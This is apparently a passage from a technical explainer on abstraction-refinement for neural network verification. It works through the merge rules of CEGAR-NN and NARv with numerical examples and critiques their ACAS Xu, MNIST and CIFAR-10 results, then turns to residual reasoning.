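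Splitting off v₂ would have worked better, even though its score is 0. Both of the merged neuron's incoming weights, 4 and −1, come from v₂. Without v₂, the other two neurons merge into one with incoming weights 2 and −2, and the output at (1, 0) falls to 30. The score doesn't reflect this because it measures how far each original neuron is from the merged one, not how the merged neuron changes when one of them is removed. With a threshold of 31, splitting off v₂ would prove the property immediately, whereas splitting off v₁ would leave an output of 33, and the next split would restore all three original neurons.

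Elboher and colleagues note that ruling out a counterexample may take several splits in a row. Each split also restores only one original neuron, so breaking up a large group is slow. They leave to future work a split that divides a group into two parts of any size.

### Why the loop ends, and at what size

CEGAR-NN does all its merging before it first calls the backend. Each refinement then adds one neuron, so the number of refinements can't exceed the number of merges. For example, if preprocessing enlarges an ACAS Xu network to 1,100 hidden neurons and merging to saturation reduces it to 22, there can be at most 1,078 refinements. If the loop undoes every merge, it ends because no counterexample can be spurious.

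The network at this point is the preprocessed one, which can have up to four times as many hidden neurons as N. Elboher and colleagues describe it as identical to N because they assume that every neuron in N already belongs to one class. For ACAS Xu, the worst case is therefore more than a thousand refinements followed by a query on about 1,100 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original query. Switching to N as soon as the refined network outgrows it would avoid this, but the published algorithm does not do so.

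The backend starts each query from scratch, as Elboher and colleagues point out in their later paper on residual reasoning, so the earlier rounds do not make the last one easier.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

To test the method, Elboher and colleagues wrote a Python program that builds the smaller networks and calls Marabou to verify them. They ran three experiments on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query.

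The first experiment ran each query once with each of the two stopping rules, keeping all other settings the same. Elboher and colleagues had expected indicator-guided abstraction to do better, but saturation was faster almost every time. They suggest that saturation may need more rounds but still take less total time because Marabou solves its coarse queries so easily. This fits the exponential growth of verification time with network size, since many failed rounds on tiny networks can take less time than one round on a large network. If the program followed the published procedure, indicator-guided abstraction was also slowed by a first round that was usually bound to fail on a fairly large network. The result may also depend on the number of sampled inputs, which the paper does not give. Liu and colleagues later found the opposite ranking on ACAS Xu robustness queries.

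Among the runs that finished, the final network had 268.8 nodes on average, compared with 310 in the original, both counting inputs and outputs. A saturated ACAS Xu network has only about 30 nodes, so the loop had to restore roughly 240 neurons per query on average. The accuracy of the saturated networks therefore does not explain why saturation performed better.

The other two experiments compared CEGAR-NN, starting from saturation, with Marabou alone. One used 90 queries, checking two properties on each of the 45 networks. Elboher and colleagues took the properties from the list published by Katz and colleagues and concentrated on whether the networks advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. The other experiment used 900 robustness queries, with 20 input points for each network and δ = 0.1.

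| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by CEGAR-NN with Marabou | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with CEGAR-NN | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time with Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average final network size (original: 310 nodes) | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

The medians cover only the queries that both tools solved, and the average sizes cover only those that CEGAR-NN solved.

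### Property queries

CEGAR-NN solved 23 more of the property queries than Marabou alone. On the queries that both solved, its median time was about 17 minutes, compared with 17.7 hours for Marabou.

Marabou's median time on the shared queries was 17.7 hours, close to the 20-hour limit, so the number of queries it solved, 35, depends heavily on that limit. A 15-hour limit would have lowered the number considerably, and a longer one might have raised it. The ratio between the medians, about 61 to 1, is better evidence of a speedup than the difference in the number of queries solved. But it comes from at most 35 queries, all of which Marabou solved within the limit.

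Surprisingly, the final networks were larger than the originals, averaging 385 nodes. Elboher and colleagues presume that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. This is plausible, since the final networks were only about a third of the maximum size of a fully preprocessed network. But the number of neurons alone cannot explain the speedup. The experiments also do not separate the effect of merging from that of preprocessing. Doing so would require running Marabou on the preprocessed networks before any merging.

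### Robustness queries

CEGAR-NN was much faster than Marabou on most of the 900 robustness queries but solved fewer of them. On the queries both tools solved, its median time was about 580 times shorter. CEGAR-NN solved 805 queries, and Marabou without merging solved all of those and 88 more.

The medians exclude these failures. If each one ran to the 20-hour limit, CEGAR-NN's failures took 1,900 hours and Marabou's took 140. To make up the 1,760-hour difference, CEGAR-NN would have to save an average of more than two hours on each of the 805 shared queries. Marabou alone solved half of those in about 15 seconds or less, so nearly all of the saving would have to come from the other half, at an average of more than four hours per query. The paper reports neither means nor totals, so it does not show whether CEGAR-NN reduced the total computing time for this set.

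Elboher and colleagues do not analyse the 88 lost queries. The likely cause is repeated refinement, which Cohen and colleagues later identified as the main weakness of CEGAR-NN.

A user who wants both speed and coverage could run the two tools side by side and take the first answer. On these queries, that would have solved all 893 with at most twice the computing time of Marabou alone. The median time would have been a fraction of a second on the queries both tools solved.

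The reported times appear to include only Marabou's queries, not the Python program's preprocessing, merging and splitting. This makes little difference when a query takes hours, but when Marabou takes only 0.026 seconds, building the network may well take longer than verifying it.

The final networks for the robustness queries averaged 104.4 nodes, 66% fewer than the originals. Elboher and colleagues take this as evidence that many neurons are unnecessary for verification. But the average excludes the 95 failed queries, which probably include those that needed the largest networks. For the property queries, which used the same 45 networks, the final networks averaged 385 nodes, so how far a network can shrink depends partly on the query.

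The 805 shared queries could also have tested whether merging in the first hidden layer was sound on ACAS Xu. Marabou solved each of them on the original network, so any query for which CEGAR-NN returned UNSAT and Marabou returned SAT would have exposed a false proof. The paper does not report whether the answers agreed.

### The baseline since then

These comparisons used an early version of Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) compares a later version with an early one on 745 queries from four other applications. The later version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. CEGAR-NN uses Marabou as its backend in every round of its loop, so a faster Marabou speeds up both tools, and the ratio between them could have risen or fallen.

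Verifiers are now also expected to answer ACAS Xu queries faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition again allowed about 116 seconds per ACAS Xu query and that most tools ran on GPUs. In the CEGAR-NN experiments, the median time on the property queries was about 9 times that limit with CEGAR-NN and about 550 times with Marabou alone.

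## How NARv halves the preprocessing cost and orders refinement

NARv, short for "Network Abstraction-Refinement for verification", keeps CEGAR-NN's loop and merge rule. It changes how much the network grows before merging, adds a second way to remove a neuron, and restricts the order in which refinement restores detail. Liu and colleagues released the method in 2022 and published it in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2024.

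### Two classes instead of four

CEGAR-NN sorts neurons both by the sign of their outgoing weights (pos or neg) and by their effect on the output (inc or dec). NARv drops the first distinction. Its preprocessing starts by labelling the output neuron inc and works backwards. Once every neuron in a layer has a label, NARv splits each neuron in the preceding layer into two copies with the same incoming weights and bias:

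- The inc copy keeps the positive weights to inc neurons and the negative weights to dec neurons.
- The dec copy keeps the negative weights to inc neurons and the positive weights to dec neurons.

Raising the value of the inc copy can only raise inc neurons and lower dec neurons, and neither change can lower the output. Raising the dec copy has the opposite effects, so it cannot raise the output. A neuron whose outgoing weights all belong to one copy does not need to be split.

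Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has outgoing weights 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and 4 to a dec neuron. CEGAR-NN would split it into three neurons, because the weights belong to the classes "pos, inc", "neg, dec" and "pos, dec". NARv splits it into only two, an inc copy with the weight 2 and a dec copy with the weights −1 and 4.

Two classes are enough because the soundness proof for merging applies to each neuron in the next layer separately. When two inc neurons merge, the merged neuron t has a value at least as high as both of theirs. Their weights to inc neurons in the next layer are never negative, so the merge cannot lower those neurons' values. Their weights to dec neurons are never positive, so the merge cannot raise those neurons' values. The output therefore cannot fall, even if t has positive weights to some neurons and negative weights to others. When two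 dec neurons merge, t's value is at most as high as both of theirs and the signs of the weights reverse, so the output again cannot fall.

An ACAS Xu network therefore grows from 300 hidden neurons to at most 600, whereas CEGAR-NN can expand it to 1,200. Liu and colleagues name this fourfold growth as one of the main reasons CEGAR-NN did worse than NARv in their own comparison.

Having fewer classes also allows merges that CEGAR-NN forbids, and these can lose more accuracy. The earlier two-layer network shows both effects:

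a = R(3x₁ + x₂), b = R(x₁ + 2x₂)

p = R(2a − 3b), q = R(a + 2b), y = p − q

Here b lowers y through both p and q, so it is a dec neuron and NARv leaves it whole, whereas CEGAR-NN splits it in two. Both methods split a into an inc copy a₁, which leads to p, and a dec copy a₂, which leads to q. NARv can then merge a₂ with b:

t = R(x₁ + x₂), p = R(2a₁ − 3t), q = R(3t), y = p − q.

The first hidden layer now has two neurons, one fewer than after CEGAR-NN's merge. But b reduced p, and its replacement t has a lower value, so p can also rise. At (1, 1), the output is −4, compared with −6 after CEGAR-NN's merge and −10 in the original network.

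### Replacing a neuron with a constant

Merging loses a lot of accuracy when the two neurons have very different incoming weights. NARv's second operation, Freeze, works on a single neuron. It replaces an inc neuron with its upper limit over the inputs that P allows, or a dec neuron with its lower limit. This never lowers an inc neuron's value or raises a dec neuron's, so the output cannot fall.

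The value of a frozen neuron no longer depends on the input, so an operation called Propagate can remove the neuron. For each neuron s in the next layer, Propagate multiplies the frozen neuron's constant value by the weight of its connection to s and adds the result to the bias of s. This does not change the function the network computes. NARv runs Propagate once, just before calling the backend.

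The example in which merging raises the output from 5 to 15 has three inc neurons:

v₁ = R(x₁ − x₂ + 1), v₂ = R(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2), v₃ = R(2x₁ − 2x₂)

y = 2v₁ + v₂ + v₃

At (1, 1) the three neurons have the values 1, 3 and 0, so y = 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives

y = 3R(4x₁ − x₂ + 2) + v₃,

which is 3·5 + 0 = 15. For freezing, Liu and colleagues assume that v₁ lies between 0 and 2, which is its exact range if both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Freezing v₁ at 2 and propagating the constant gives

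y = v₂ + v₃ + 4,

which is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. Both operations remove one neuron, but freezing adds 2 to the output at this input and merging adds 10.

Freezing is not always the better choice, as the four corners of the input range show:

| Input | Original | v₁ and v₂ merged | v₁ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 15 | 7 |

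At (0, 1), the merged network's output is closer to the original's, because the merged neuron's value still varies with the input while the frozen neuron's is constant. But the highest output matters most for a verification query. All the outgoing weights are positive, so each network reaches its maximum at a corner of the input region. With the frozen network, we can prove that y never exceeds 12, which is the true maximum. With the merged network, we can prove only that y never exceeds 20.

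Freezing some neurons loses little or no precision. A neuron that is inactive on every allowed input already has the constant value 0. A dec neuron that is inactive on at least one allowed input has a lower limit of 0, so freezing it deletes it. In a robustness query with a small δ, the limits are close together, so freezing most neurons loses little precision. At the other extreme, freezing the whole last hidden layer turns the output into a constant, which is the upper limit that bound propagation would give.

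Freezing also remains sound in the first hidden layer, where negative inputs can make merging unsound, because it relies only on the neuron's limits and not on the sign of its inputs. In the absolute-value network y = R(x) + R(−x) with −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, the first neuron's upper limit is 0. Freezing that neuron leaves R(−x), which is exact, whereas merging the two neurons gave a false proof.

The same condition limits another suggestion by Liu and colleagues, that NARv could handle any activation function that never falls as its input rises, such as the sigmoid or tanh. They tested only ReLU. Freezing works with both the sigmoid and tanh, and merging works with the sigmoid because its values are positive. But tanh takes negative values, so the merge rule could fail in any hidden layer. Adding 1 to each tanh value and adjusting the next layer's biases to compensate would fix this, because tanh never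 goes below −1.

### Computing the limits only once

Freezing requires bounds on every neuron's value, which NARv gets from ReluVal, a verifier that propagates intervals written in terms of the network's inputs. Each merge or freeze changes the values in later layers, so bounds computed on the original network may no longer hold for the current one. Recomputing them after every step would take too long.

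NARv uses the original limits throughout. A small network with inputs between 0 and 1 shows why this is safe:

u₁ = R(x₁), u₂ = R(x₂), v = R(u₁ + u₂), y = v.

The upper limit of v is 2. Merging u₁ and u₂ gives a neuron R(x₁ + x₂) with outgoing weight 2, so v can now reach 4. If NARv then freezes v at the original limit of 2, the current network's output drops from as much as 4 to 2. This drop is safe because the original output never exceeds 2.

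Liu and colleagues prove that any mixture of merges and freezes gives the same network as a sequence in which all the freezes come first, starting with the last hidden layer, and the merges follow in their original order. When NARv freezes a neuron in this reordered sequence, the layers before it have not yet changed, so the original limits still apply. Each step therefore produces an over-approximation of the previous network, and the final network over-approximates the original.

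### Choosing between merging and freezing

NARv estimates how much accuracy each option would lose. It first assigns every hidden neuron v a typical value, the midpoint of its limits:

V(v) = (ub(v) + lb(v)) / 2,

where ub and lb are the upper and lower limits. It selects the neuron with the smallest V, on the assumption that a neuron with a small value contributes little to the output. It then compares freezing this neuron with merging it into each other neuron of the same layer and label.

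The estimated loss from freezing is the distance between the constant and V. For both inc and dec neurons, this equals half the width of the neuron's range:

L_f(v) = (ub(v) − lb(v)) / 2.

The estimated loss from merging neurons j and k into t is

L_m(j, k) = ρ(j, t)·V(j) + ρ(k, t)·V(k),

where ρ(j, t) is the total change in j's incoming weights divided by their total size:

ρ(j, t) = Σ_r |w(r, t) − w(r, j)| / Σ_r |w(r, j)|.

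NARv carries out the option with the smallest loss, updates the values and repeats. It searches for partners for only one neuron at a time, whereas CEGAR-NN compares every pair in the network before each merge.

Liu and colleagues do not apply the rule to their three-neuron example, but its numbers are easy to work out. With inputs between 0 and 1, the upper limits of v₁, v₂ and v₃ are 2, 6 and 2, and their lower limits are all 0. Their typical values are therefore 1, 3 and 1. Suppose NARv breaks the tie for the smallest value by selecting v₁:

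| Option | Calculation | Estimated loss | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze v₁ | (2 − 0)/2 | 1 | 12 |
| Merge v₁ with v₂ | (3/2)·1 + (2/7)·3 | 2.36 | 20 |
| Merge v₁ with v₃ | (1/2)·1 + (1/4)·1 | 0.75 | 15 |

The rule correctly ranks freezing above the merge with v₂, but it prefers the merge with v₃ to both. Selecting v₃ first would lead to the same merge. The resulting network is

y = 3R(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + R(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2),

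and its highest output is 9 + 6 = 15, at (1, 0). If the query asks whether y can exceed 13, this network returns a spurious counterexample, while the frozen network would have proved the property. The estimate misses this partly because it leaves out biases. Merging raises the bias of v₃ from 0 to 1 without adding to the loss. It also leaves out outgoing weights, as CEGAR-NN's pair rule does.

To decide when to stop, NARv uses the sampled inputs of CEGAR-NN's indicator-guided abstraction, and it too keeps the step that caused the violation.

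### Merging the same neurons in a different order

The order of merging does not matter within one layer, but it can matter across adjacent layers. Liu and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and four hidden neurons, all inc:

v₁ = R(x), v₂ = R(x)

v₃ = R(3v₁ + v₂), v₄ = R(v₁ + 2v₂)

y = v₃ + v₄

For positive x, v₃ is 4x and v₄ is 3x, so y = 7x. There are two merges to make, and either can come first.

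If v₁ and v₂ merge first, the new neuron is R(x). Its weights to v₃ and v₄ are 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 2 = 3, and the output is still 7x because v₁ and v₂ were identical. Merging v₃ and v₄ then takes the larger incoming weight, max(4, 3) = 4, and gives an outgoing weight of 2, so the output becomes 2·4x = 8x.

If v₃ and v₄ merge first, the merged neuron takes the larger weight from each of v₁ and v₂, max(3, 1) = 3 and max(1, 2) = 2. Its value is R(3v₁ + 2v₂) = 5x, so the output is 10x. Then merging v₁ and v₂ adds their outgoing weights, 3 + 2 = 5, and leaves the output at 10x.

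The results differ because the two sequences take sums and maxima in different orders. The first adds up the weights into each neuron and then takes the maximum, max(3 + 1, 1 + 2) = 4. The second takes the largest weight from each source and then adds, max(3, 1) + max(1, 2) = 5. A maximum of sums is never larger than the corresponding sum of maxima, so merging the earlier layer first is at least as accurate here.

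This contradicts a claim on which CEGAR-NN bases its refinement. Elboher and colleagues state that the merged network's weights depend only on how the neurons are grouped, not on the order of merging. The 8x and 10x networks have the same groups, {v₁, v₂} and {v₃, v₄}, but different weights. The counterexample applies to CEGAR-NN because all four neurons are "pos, inc" in its terms, so it allows both merging sequences.

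Their second claim is that refinement never raises the output. They argue that merging the two separated parts again would turn the refined network back into the previous one. Suppose the current network is the one with the output 8x, and refinement separates v₁ from v₂. CEGAR-NN recomputes the weights from the original network and the new groups {v₁}, {v₂} and {v₃, v₄}. The merged neuron again receives 3 from v₁ and 2 from v₂, and the output is

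2R(3v₁ + 2v₂) = 10x.

The refined network has one more neuron and is less accurate than the one it replaces. Merging v₁ and v₂ again leaves the output at 10x rather than restoring 8x, so the argument fails.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the query is whether y can exceed 7.5. On the 8x network, the counterexamples are the inputs above 0.9375, all of them spurious. After the refinement, every input above 0.75 is a spurious counterexample. Separating v₃ from v₄ instead would have given 7x and proved the property immediately. CEGAR-NN would choose that split here, because at x = 1 its score is 3 for v₄ and 0 for the other neurons. But the score is a heuristic, and the claim was supposed to hold for every split.

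CEGAR-NN remains sound despite the error. The refined network's output of 10x is still above the original 7x, as it is for any sequence of permitted merges, so a proof on that network remains valid. The loop also still ends, because each refinement restores a neuron. However, CEGAR-NN loses the guarantee of progress, because a refinement can bring back counterexamples that the previous network had excluded.

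Both claims would hold if the program computed every network, including the first, from its groups with one fixed formula. For an inc group B and a group A in the layer before it, the weight from A to B could always be

Σ_{u in A} max_{v in B} w(u, v),

with the minimum in place of the maximum if B is dec. Splitting an inc group then takes the maximum over fewer neurons, which cannot raise its incoming weights, and divides its outgoing weights between the two parts. The output therefore cannot rise, and the same argument covers dec groups with the directions reversed. The price is accuracy, because this formula corresponds to merging the later layer first and gives 10x in the example. CEGAR-NN's published procedure for indicator-guided abstraction works differently. It computes each merge from the current network's weights and can move between layers in any order, so its first network may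 be tighter than the formula's.

### The dependency graph

NARv solves the problem by restricting which steps refinement may undo. Split reverses a particular merge, and Recover reverses a freeze. Liu and colleagues take the reordered sequence, with all the freezes first, and define when one step depends on another:

1. A step in one layer depends on every freeze in any later layer.
2. A merge depends on the merges that produced the neurons it combines.
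3. A merge depends on every earlier merge in the two adjacent layers.

These relations form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps it depends on. NARv may undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. Liu and colleagues prove that the refined network N″ then satisfies

N(x) ≤ N″(x) ≤ N′(x),

where N is the original network and N′ the one before refinement.

In the 8x network, v₃ and v₄ were merged after v₁ and v₂, and their merge depends on the earlier one. NARv can therefore undo only the merge of v₃ and v₄, which restores the 7x network and rules out the harmful split.

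The first rule covers frozen neurons. In the network where v = R(u₁ + u₂), suppose NARv has merged u₁ and u₂ and frozen v at 2. Recovering v while u₁ and u₂ are still merged would raise the highest output from 2 to 4, so the rule requires NARv to separate u₁ and u₂ first. The output stays at 2 until NARv recovers v, which restores the original network.

Liu and colleagues write that refining without these restrictions may be unsound. In both examples, however, the forbidden refinement would still over-approximate the original network if the program recomputed all the weights. The restriction is needed there to keep the output from rising. It also ensures that undoing a merge is well defined. If v₃ and v₄ merge first and v₁ and v₂ merge later, the old incoming weights of v₃ and v₄ belong to edges from v₁ and v₂, which no longer exist as separate neurons.

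The restriction can rule out the best step. In the 10x network, v₃ and v₄ merged first, so NARv can only separate v₁ and v₂ at this step. This adds a neuron but leaves the output at 10x. Separating v₃ and v₄ instead would have given 7x with three hidden neurons, because v₁ and v₂ could stay merged. NARv has to undo both merges and ends up with all four neurons.

Deeper networks have longer chains of dependencies. Under the first rule, NARv cannot recover a neuron frozen in the last hidden layer until it has undone every merge and freeze in the earlier layers. Merges are less restricted, because merges in non-adjacent layers do not depend directly on each other. But the value-guided rule may switch between layers from one step to the next, and each switch between adjacent layers adds dependencies. Liu and colleagues do not measure how often the graph blocks the step that would have helped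 most.

Among the steps that the graph allows, NARv uses the spurious counterexample x to choose one. For a merge, the score is the difference between the sum of the original neurons' values and the merged neuron's value:

|Σ_k v_k(x) − v̄(x)|.

For a freeze, it is the difference between the neuron's true value and the constant. NARv keeps undoing the highest-scoring step until x no longer violates the property, and only then calls the backend again. An unhelpful refinement, such as the first split in the 10x network, therefore adds a neuron but does not require an extra verification round.

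The score for merges is a poor measure of the error. In the three-neuron example at (1, 1), merging v₁ and v₂ scores |1 + 3 − 5| = 1 and freezing v₁ scores |1 − 2| = 1, but the merge raises the output by 10 and the freeze by only 2. A harmful merge can even score 0. In the network y = R(x₁) + R(3x₂), the neurons have values 1 and 3 at (1, 1), and the merged neuron R(x₁ + 3x₂) has value 4. The score is |1 + 3 − 4| = 0, but the merge doubles the output from 4 to 8. The published pseudocode selects only steps that score above 0, so it would select none here, and an implementation needs a fallback.

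### Results with Marabou and Planet

To test whether NARv speeds up its backends, Liu and colleagues ran Marabou and Planet with and without it on robustness queries. Both backends are complete, so NARv is too. One network classifies MNIST digits and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The other classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and has six hidden layers of 100 neurons. For each value of δ, they ran 25 MNIST queries or 12 CIFAR-10 queries, each with a 10-hour limit. To make the queries difficult, Liu and colleagues chose values of δ just below the estimated point where the networks stop being robust, about 0.06 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10.

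Each cell gives the number of queries solved, followed by the average time in seconds:

| Network and δ | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou | Planet alone | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25 (60.3) | 25 (99.5) | 25 (366) | 25 (119) |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 22 (7,085) | 25 (972) | 25 (1,182) | 25 (260) |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 15 (17,063) | 25 (2,458) | 25 (1,143) | 25 (454) |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 7 (28,465) | 20 (8,057) | 25 (1,276) | 25 (586) |
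| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 (8,824) | 12 (1,582) | 1 (34,642) | 8 (12,682) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 4 (28,516) | 8 (12,545) | 0 (36,000) | 7 (19,097) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 0 (36,000) | 7 (15,242) | 0 (36,000) | 3 (15,250) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 0 (36,000) | 7 (15,201) | 0 (36,000) | 3 (21,187) |

NARv helped Marabou most on the harder queries. On MNIST with δ = 0.05, it solved 20 of the 25 queries, while Marabou alone solved 7. Across all 48 CIFAR-10 queries, it solved 34 and Marabou alone solved 16.

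The averages seem to count a timeout as the full 36,000 seconds, since a backend that solved nothing has exactly that average. They therefore don't show how quickly NARv finished the queries it solved. On MNIST with δ = 0.05, subtracting the timeouts leaves an average of about 18 minutes for the 20 queries that NARv solved and about two and a half hours for the 7 that Marabou solved. On CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.004, NARv with Marabou solved 7 queries in less than six minutes on average and timed out on the rest, while Marabou alone solved none within the 10-hour limit. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the answers were SAT, which matters because a genuine counterexample can end the loop in the first round, however inaccurate the smaller network is.

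Two results for NARv with Planet do not fit this way of counting. If 9 of the 12 CIFAR-10 queries timed out at both δ = 0.003 and δ = 0.004, each average would be at least 27,000 seconds, but the reported averages are 15,250 and 21,187. Some runs may have stopped early without an answer, or the number of solved queries may be wrong. The averages would fit seven solved queries at δ = 0.003 and five at δ = 0.004.

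On the easiest MNIST queries, with δ = 0.02, NARv increased Marabou's average time from 60.3 to 99.5 seconds. When the backend takes only a minute, the time spent computing limits, removing neurons and running failed rounds can exceed the time saved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NARv may not help on very easy queries and suggest trying a quick, incomplete verifier first. But whether a query is easy depends on the backend, since NARv cut Planet's average time on the same 25 queries by about two thirds.

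The choice of backend sometimes mattered more than the use of NARv. On MNIST with δ = 0.05, Planet without NARv solved all 25 queries in an average of 21 minutes, while NARv with Marabou solved 20 and averaged more than two hours. On CIFAR-10, Marabou was the stronger backend. NARv improved both backends, which is better evidence for the method than a gain with only one, but the tests cover only one network from each dataset. They also omit verifiers based mainly on bound propagation, which Liu and colleagues suggest as a possible backend for future work.

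The experiments do not show which of NARv's changes produced the gains. Running it without Freeze, or with CEGAR-NN's four classes, would have separated their effects. Freeze plausibly accounts for much of the speedup, since the small values of δ keep the neurons' limits close together.

NARv uses counterexamples to decide which neurons to restore. Fu Song, one of its developers, later co-wrote *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), which uses them inside the backend to guide a complete verifier's case splits.

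## How residual reasoning and CLEVEREST cut the cost of each round

When a round fails in CEGAR-NN or NARv, the backend starts from scratch, even though the previous search may have taken hours and the new network may differ from the old one by a single neuron. Each failed round also takes a full backend call to show that the smaller network was too coarse, when testing a few inputs could often have shown this.

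Residual reasoning carries part of the backend's search over to the next round. CLEVEREST uses a quick adversarial attack to look for spurious counterexamples, so the loop calls the backend less often. Both keep CEGAR-NN's classes and merge rule.

### Remembering closed branches

A complete backend's case splits form a search tree. The backend closes a branch once it proves that no input there violates the property, and it stops as soon as it finds a violation. In a failed round, it may therefore close many branches before it reaches the spurious counterexample.

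Elboher and colleagues store what the backend learned from closed branches in a formula Γ. Each neuron i has a variable rᵢ, which is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. Γ is a list of clauses that every violation must satisfy. For example, the clause

(r₁ ∨ ¬r₂ ∨ ¬r₃)

means that in any violation neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is inactive or neuron 3 is inactive. If the backend has already fixed neuron 1 as inactive and neuron 2 as active, neuron 3 must be inactive, and the backend can skip the branch where it is active. This kind of deduction is called unit propagation.

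A clause learned on one network is useful only if it still holds on the next. The paper's example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and asks whether y can exceed 14. The smaller network N′ merges two pairs of neurons in the second hidden layer. One of the merged neurons, v, is inc and replaces v₁ and v₂. While checking N′, the backend proves that no input that makes v active gives an output above 14. It then finds the input (0, 1), which leaves v inactive and gives 16. The original network outputs only 9 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and refinement splits v back into v₁ and v₂. The backend can now start on the refined network N″ with the clause

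(¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂),

which rules out every case where v₁ and v₂ are both active. If the backend fixes v₁ as active, it can immediately fix v₂ as inactive.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some input x violates the property on N″ while v₁ and v₂ are both active.
2. N′ and N″ are identical in the layers before v, so v receives the same values as v₁ and v₂. By the merge rule, the sum entering v is then at least as high as the sum entering v₁, and v is active in N′.
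3. Splitting v cannot raise the output, so N′(x) ≥ N″(x) > 14. Then x also violates the property on N′ with v active, which the backend has already ruled out.

Step 2 works if either v₁ or v₂ is active. The argument therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the published clause, namely that no violation on N″ can have either neuron active. This would remove three of the four combinations of states, whereas the published clause removes only one. The paper's supporting lemma is weaker than necessary for the same reason. When the sum entering a merged inc neuron is negative, both of the original sums are negative, not just one.

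The difference grows with further refinement. When v₁ splits into two neurons, the method replaces ¬r₁ with an "or" of two negated variables. If v had replaced ten original neurons, then after nine splits the clause would exclude only the case in which all ten are active, while the stronger version would exclude every case in which at least one is active.

In this example, the backend has ruled out every violation with v active, so every counterexample on N′ leaves v inactive. The same inputs leave v₁ and v₂ inactive. All three neurons therefore output 0, and splitting v doesn't change the network's output at those inputs. N″ still outputs 16 at (0, 1), and the loop has to refine again, so the clause speeds up a round that cannot prove the property. CEGAR-NN's own refinement score for v₁ and v₂ would be 0 at (0, 1).

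This happens when the backend rules out the active state of an inc neuron v everywhere. If the backend has ruled out that state only in combination with the states of other neurons, spurious counterexamples with v active may exist elsewhere in the tree, and splitting v can remove them. In that case, the clause excludes part of a search that could succeed.

### When a clause stays valid

The general theorem covers both inc and dec neurons. If v is inc and the backend finds no violation with v active, Γ gains the clause (¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂). If v is dec and the backend finds no violation with v inactive, Γ gains (r₁ ∨ r₂). The dec case holds because a merged dec neuron takes the smaller incoming weights, so v must be inactive if v₁ and v₂ are both inactive.

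A closed branch usually depends on the states of several neurons, so Elboher and colleagues let the backend use a clause only under these guard conditions:

- The searches on N′ and N″ have fixed the same states for the neurons in earlier layers and for the other neurons in v's layer.
- The state of v in the closed branch matches those of v₁ and v₂ in the new one.
- The backend has fixed every inc neuron in later layers as active and every dec neuron there as inactive.

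The restriction on later layers is necessary because merging changes the values there. An inc neuron in a later layer has a value in N′ at least as high as in N″. If it is active in N″, it is also active in N′, so a violation on N″ falls into the branch that the backend closed. If it is inactive in N″, it may still be active in N′, and the violation would then belong to a different branch of the earlier search, which the backend may never have closed. For dec neurons, the directions are reversed.

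This argument applies only to later neurons whose states the closed branch fixed. If the backend closed a branch without splitting on a later neuron, the result covers both of that neuron's states. Requiring the backend to fix every later neuron is safe but stricter than necessary. In the paper's example, v is in the last hidden layer, so this requirement has no effect. For a neuron merged in the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, the backend would have to fix every neuron in the five layers after it, which would leave little of the search to skip.

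The theorem also requires refinement to undo merges in reverse order. Otherwise, the inequality N′(x) ≥ N″(x) can fail, as in the network whose output rose from 8x to 10x when CEGAR-NN separated two neurons out of order. Undoing the latest merge returns to the previous network in the sequence, whose output was no higher. But the counterexample then no longer helps to choose which neuron to restore. In the published rules, a refinement step always undoes the most recent merge, however little it contributed to the false alarm.

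### Why the backend is no longer a black box

CEGAR-NN sends its backend a query and needs only an answer and, for SAT, a counterexample, so Liu and colleagues could run NARv with either Marabou or Planet. Residual reasoning requires a record of which branches the backend closed and must also intervene in the backend's search as it runs, so each new backend's code has to be modified.

Elboher and colleagues modified Reluplex, the algorithm at the core of Marabou, and called the result AR⁴. Besides Γ, it stores a list of the neurons each merged neuron replaced and a list of the case splits on the current branch. When the backend closes a branch, AR⁴ turns those splits into a new clause. After every case split, it checks whether any clause whose guard conditions hold determines another neuron's state. When refinement splits a merged neuron, AR⁴ rewrites the clauses in terms of the new neurons.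 The journal version, *On applying residual reasoning within neural network verification* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2024), also extends Marabou.

Most of this machinery is necessary because the network changes between queries. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse clauses in a simpler setting, where the network is fixed and the second query allows only a subset of the first query's inputs. Any violation in the smaller set is also a violation in the larger one, so every clause carries over without renaming or guard conditions. They also used Marabou, with a separate logic solver to manage the clauses. When they searched for the largest δ at which an MNIST classifier stays robust around a given image, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, where Marabou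 split the input range whenever it ran out of time, reuse cut the average by about half, from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

Clauses can also help within a single query. Kaulen and colleagues say that NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, combines this kind of clause learning with abstraction.

### Residual reasoning on ACAS Xu

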